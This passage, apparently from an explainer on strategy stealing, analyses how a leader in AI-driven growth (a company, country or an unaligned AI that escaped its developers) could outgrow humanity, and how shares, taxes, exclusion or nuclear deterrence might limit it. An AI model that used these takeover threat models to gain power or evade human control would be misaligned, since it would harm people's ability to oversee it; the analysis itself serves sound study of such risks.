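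While growth is still accelerating, the tolerable lag shrinks as doublings get shorter. On a hyperbolic path, a lag of τ gives the leader an advantage of 1 + τ/D, where D is the length of the leader's latest doubling. A factor of 11 therefore allows a lag of ten times D, or ten months when the latest doubling took one month. That is almost three times the limit under steady monthly doublings. A group that was always a year late would keep a share above 90% only until the leader's latest doubling took about five weeks.

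An uncertain lag can reduce humans' expected share more than a fixed lag of the same average length. Suppose humans start with 99% of the economy, output doubles every month, and humans have a 90% chance of being one month late and a 10% chance of being twelve months late. Their average lag is 2.1 months. A fixed lag of that length would leave them with 96%, but their expected share is only 88%, because being twelve months late would leave them with about 2%.

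All these limits assume that the follower eventually grows as fast as the leader. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's argument, gives the example of an investor who doubles their money every year while a competitor triples theirs. The competitor ends up with nearly all the wealth. At those rates, a slower-growing group that started with 99% of the wealth would fall to 90% after about six years and to half after about eleven. The essay also suggests two reasons why humans might be stuck in the investor's position: they may not understand the AI's strategy, or they may understand it but be unable to carry it out.

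### A company against the rest of the world

The same question arises for the leader in Davidson's example of a company that outgrows everyone else. The company needs about 8.6 doublings to grow its $1 trillion of physical capital past the rest of the world's $400 trillion. It has to finish before another company automates AI research and gathers a similar number of chips. Davidson allows nine months, which is just enough if capital doubles monthly. If each doubling took five weeks, the company would need almost ten months and would miss the deadline.

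The company could not gain a majority by buying what others own, so its machines would have to build more machines. Davidson notes that even at $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, buying half of what the rest of the world owns would take 200 years.

Davidson first counted the nine months from when the company develops AGI. He reasoned that if the rest of the world reached AGI while it still had more capital than the company, it would build more in its next doubling than the company had ever built, learn more from doing so, and then grow faster. A reader asked why the count should start so early. Davidson agreed that a company with much smarter AI might learn more from each machine it built, and he moved the start to the end of the software intelligence explosion. When rivals catch up after that point, their AI is about as good as the company's,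 so the company must have overtaken them in physical capital by then. The later start gives the company more time to experiment with robots, and better AI to design them, before it needs capital that doubles every month.

The same reader pointed out that growth could start more slowly if it sped up along the way. If the doubling time starts at 2.4 months and the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of capital, the company still grows 400-fold in nine months.

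Davidson then described a case he considered more plausible, with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at one month and gets shorter. The company now needs 10.6 doublings to reach $400 trillion. If the doubling time stayed at one month, it would have only $16 trillion when its lead ended. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital, it would pass $400 trillion in about four months. The result depends almost entirely on how quickly robots improve, which nobody can estimate well. Davidson would still bet against the company, though less confidently than before.

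The target of $400 trillion may also be too high. Another reader argued that a company with far more skilled labour than anyone else wouldn't need half the world's capital. Much of that capital is buildings and roads that do little to help produce robots. If only a tenth of it counted, the company would need 5.3 doublings instead of 8.6.

But the company would probably have to share its gains. Davidson expects it to move much faster if it uses existing firms' knowledge and machines, and those firms can ask for a large share of the profits. ASML, for example, could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with a rival.

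### Trade and the threshold of half

In Davidson's model of superexponential growth, larger economies grow faster. If countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while the other three-quarters formed a bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

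Davidson's illustration gives every country advanced AI at the same time, so it leaves out the lag. An early start could let a smaller leader cross the threshold. To go from 25% to 50% of world output, the United States would need to gain 1.6 doublings on the rest of the world. That would take 19 months if its output doubled every year, or 48 days if it doubled every month. It could then restrict trade and pull further ahead, if it kept its methods from spreading.

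In Forethought's essay, Davidson doubts that the United States could instead use trade to get past half of world output. A country with a quarter of world output would shrink in relative terms if it refused to trade, so its threat to refuse is weak. He thinks the natural bargain would divide the gains so that each side keeps its existing share, and he notes that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority. Even if the two sides gained equally in absolute terms, the American share would approach half without passing it.

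Trade protects only those inside the larger bloc. According to Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. They could in principle exclude everyone else, but losing Australia alone would put them below half.

The threshold also gives less protection against a company or an AI than against a country. A company can own factories in every bloc, and its economic share can rise while the balance between countries stays the same.

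### Buying or renting the leader's technology

A follower that can't yet copy a method may be able to pay for its use. Its output then starts growing at once, but part of the growth goes to the leader. Suppose everyone's capital doubles at the same rate, and followers pay the leader a tenth of the new capital they produce. Total capital grows as before, but the followers' part grows more slowly, and after n doublings of the total they hold:

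followers' share = starting share × 2^(−0.1n)

The next table compares this with doing nothing until the follower has its own copy.

| Length of the delay in doublings | Share of a 99% group that waits | Share if it rents for a tenth of its growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 92% | 80% |
| 6 | 61% | 65% |
| 12 | 2.4% | 43% |

If the delay is less than about 5.6 doublings, a large majority keeps more of its share by waiting than by renting, because when 99% of the world pays a rival that started with 1%, even a small fee is enormous compared with what the rival owns. Renting is much better if the delay is long or the fee is low. It also makes the followers far richer. After six doublings, a group that rents has 42 times its original capital, while the capital of a group that waits hasn't grown. Most people would surely choose to rent, even when they would lose more influence by doing so.

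Buying machines can also shorten the lag. Davidson points out that when an American firm sells a machine to a foreign firm, other firms in the buyer's country learn something about how to make it, and the seller doesn't charge for this. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban such sales or demand a price that covered what the whole foreign economy learned, which Davidson thinks would take very impressive coordination.

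This remedy works only if the leader is willing to sell. Davidson argued that countries with money could buy advanced AI and new physical technology, and so take part in settling space. Kokotajlo answered that a leader with no close rival would refuse to sell anything that let others compete for the same resources. If he is right, followers can buy consumer goods and medicines from the leader but not the machines that would restore their share.

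### Shares and taxes

Followers can also keep their share by owning part of the leader. If followers own a fraction q of the leader's capital and hold a share s directly, their total share is s + q(1 − s). With monthly doublings and a one-year lag, humans who started with 99% would hold 2.4% directly. If they also owned half of the leader, they would have 51% in total.

Small holdings help much less. A group that wants to keep 90% and owns a tenth of the leader can be 3.6 doublings late instead of 3.5, which is about five extra days if output doubles monthly. The group's fraction of the leader may also shrink, because leaders that grow quickly often issue new shares to fund their growth. An unaligned AI that had escaped its developers' control would have no reason to honour anybody's shares.

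Taxes can preserve some of the followers' share even if they owned none of the leader's capital beforehand. Suppose the AI in Christiano's example doubles its capital every month for a year while humans' own capital doesn't grow, but humans tax away half of the capital the AI adds. The AI's capital grows 64-fold instead of 4,096-fold, and humans end the year with 72% of total capital. With a 10% tax, they end with 14%. If the followers' share starts above the tax rate, it never falls below that rate, however long the lag lasts. Christiano suggests that a majority might tax savers to recover some of the influence it loses to an AI that saves more.

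Governments can tax production within their borders even if foreigners own it. Davidson notes that if American companies built their robot factories in Germany, the output would count as German and Germany could tax it. He expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States, at least at first.

Kokotajlo accepted that other countries would collect substantial taxes if the country with the most advanced AI allowed it, but he questioned how much of the distant future the money would buy. Property rights over other galaxies would depend on whoever built the spacecraft, and the German government might be unable to enforce a claim even with a large budget. Taxes and shares both give others income from the leader's growth, but only while the leader obeys the law or someone can make it do so.

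### Stopping the leader without copying it

Christiano does not think a large human coalition would have to rely on copying. In his conclusion he writes that a majority "can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". Kokotajlo thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a large enough head start, but he similarly concedes that this would happen only if other countries didn't attack it or impose a very strong embargo. He adds that an embargo might fail if the country needed few outside materials to begin building a robot economy.

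This remedy also has a deadline. If the AI's output doubles every month, a majority that starts with 99% of output and doesn't grow loses its lead after 6.6 months. If the majority needs ten times the AI's output to stop the AI safely, it has only 3.3 months to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

The deadline could be earlier still if the leader's weapons improve along with its factories. Kokotajlo suggested in 2025 that a lead of 20 or perhaps 40 years in military technology would let a small country defeat a large one. At 100 times the normal pace, a leader would make 20 years of progress in about ten weeks. His figures are rough, but they give a reason not to assume that others are safe until the leader's output equals theirs.

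A majority could also stop a minority without force by excluding it from trade and technology. But exclusion sets a precedent. In Davidson's example of 100 people, the 51 who outgrow the rest might later split in the same way, and seven such rounds would leave only two people. Someone who joined the first majority without knowing who would join the later ones would have about a 4% chance of being one of the final two. Before the first split, each person has 1% of the total and a 2% chance of ending with half, so the expected gain is zero and anyone who dislikes risk should refuse to start the process.

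Davidson thinks people might start it anyway, either because they accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or because AI helps them make binding promises not to exclude each other. He relies more on shared ideology and on a government's power to keep its country together. A commenter replied that a government can resist its richest citizens only because the population supports it. If AI made most people economically unimportant, a small elite might be able to exclude them from the group.

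A shared cause could hold together humans who exclude an unaligned AI, since most people could accept a division between humans and AI, and that division doesn't suggest another one. It would work less well if the AI had human partners who profited from it, because the majority would then have to exclude those people too.

### Nuclear weapons and the power to coerce

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that Davidson's argument moves too quickly from economic size to domination. In an email exchange about the essay, he pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Russia is therefore 3.9 doublings behind, and North Korea about ten. Yet the United States can't dominate either country, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

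Before nuclear weapons, a state needed a large population and an advanced economy to defend itself. Now it needs a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating force. Winter-Levy, interviewed with his co-author Nikita Lalwani on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about the outcome will run a higher risk of nuclear war.

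If this is right, a nuclear-armed follower could lose most of its economic share at a lag far too short for others to coerce it. Deterrence protects a state's territory and government because the state cares about them enough to risk nuclear war. It would do less to stop a leader from claiming asteroids or sunlight, because few governments would threaten war over resources they couldn't yet use. A follower could therefore stay safe from invasion and still end up with a tiny part of the economy.

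Davidson accepted that he should have addressed deterrence. He replied that a country with such an economic lead would also have a large technological lead, and at some point could probably remove its rivals' ability to strike back. He called this more speculative than the rest of his argument, but pointed out that the scenario already involves machines that double every month.

Lalwani describes three ways to prevent a second strike. A state could find and destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. AI might help with each, for instance by combining sonar, satellite images and magnetic readings to find submarines. Winter-Levy doubts this would be easy. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes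 collide with each other. The attacker has to find every submarine, since one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, writes in her summary that even a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged.

The defender can also respond by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, and guarding the waters where its submarines patrol. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

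Such forecasts assume that both sides have time to adapt, so the length of the lag still matters. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that states have kept their deterrents only because weapons improved slowly enough for rivals to respond, and that automated military research could put the leader years or decades ahead. If progress were 100 times faster than normal, 20 years of progress would take less than three months. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also warns that a large AI lead could change the position that has held since the late 1950s. Lalwani agrees that a fast takeoff could change her conclusions about deterrence, though she doubts that a president would trust an AI that claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was.

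How large the gap becomes therefore matters much more than when a country first develops superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the United States would not automatically become supreme if China reached superintelligence a week later, and that China would probably keep its position if its AI always remained nearly as good. If economies double every month, a week's delay is less than a quarter of a doubling, but a year's delay is twelve doublings, a larger gap than the one between the American and North Korean economies today.

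Deterrence would also work differently against an unaligned AI, which has no cities to protect but needs chips and power stations that people could destroy. People depend on much of the same infrastructure, so carrying out the threat would hurt them too. If the AI could survive the damage better than they could, it would be less likely to back down.
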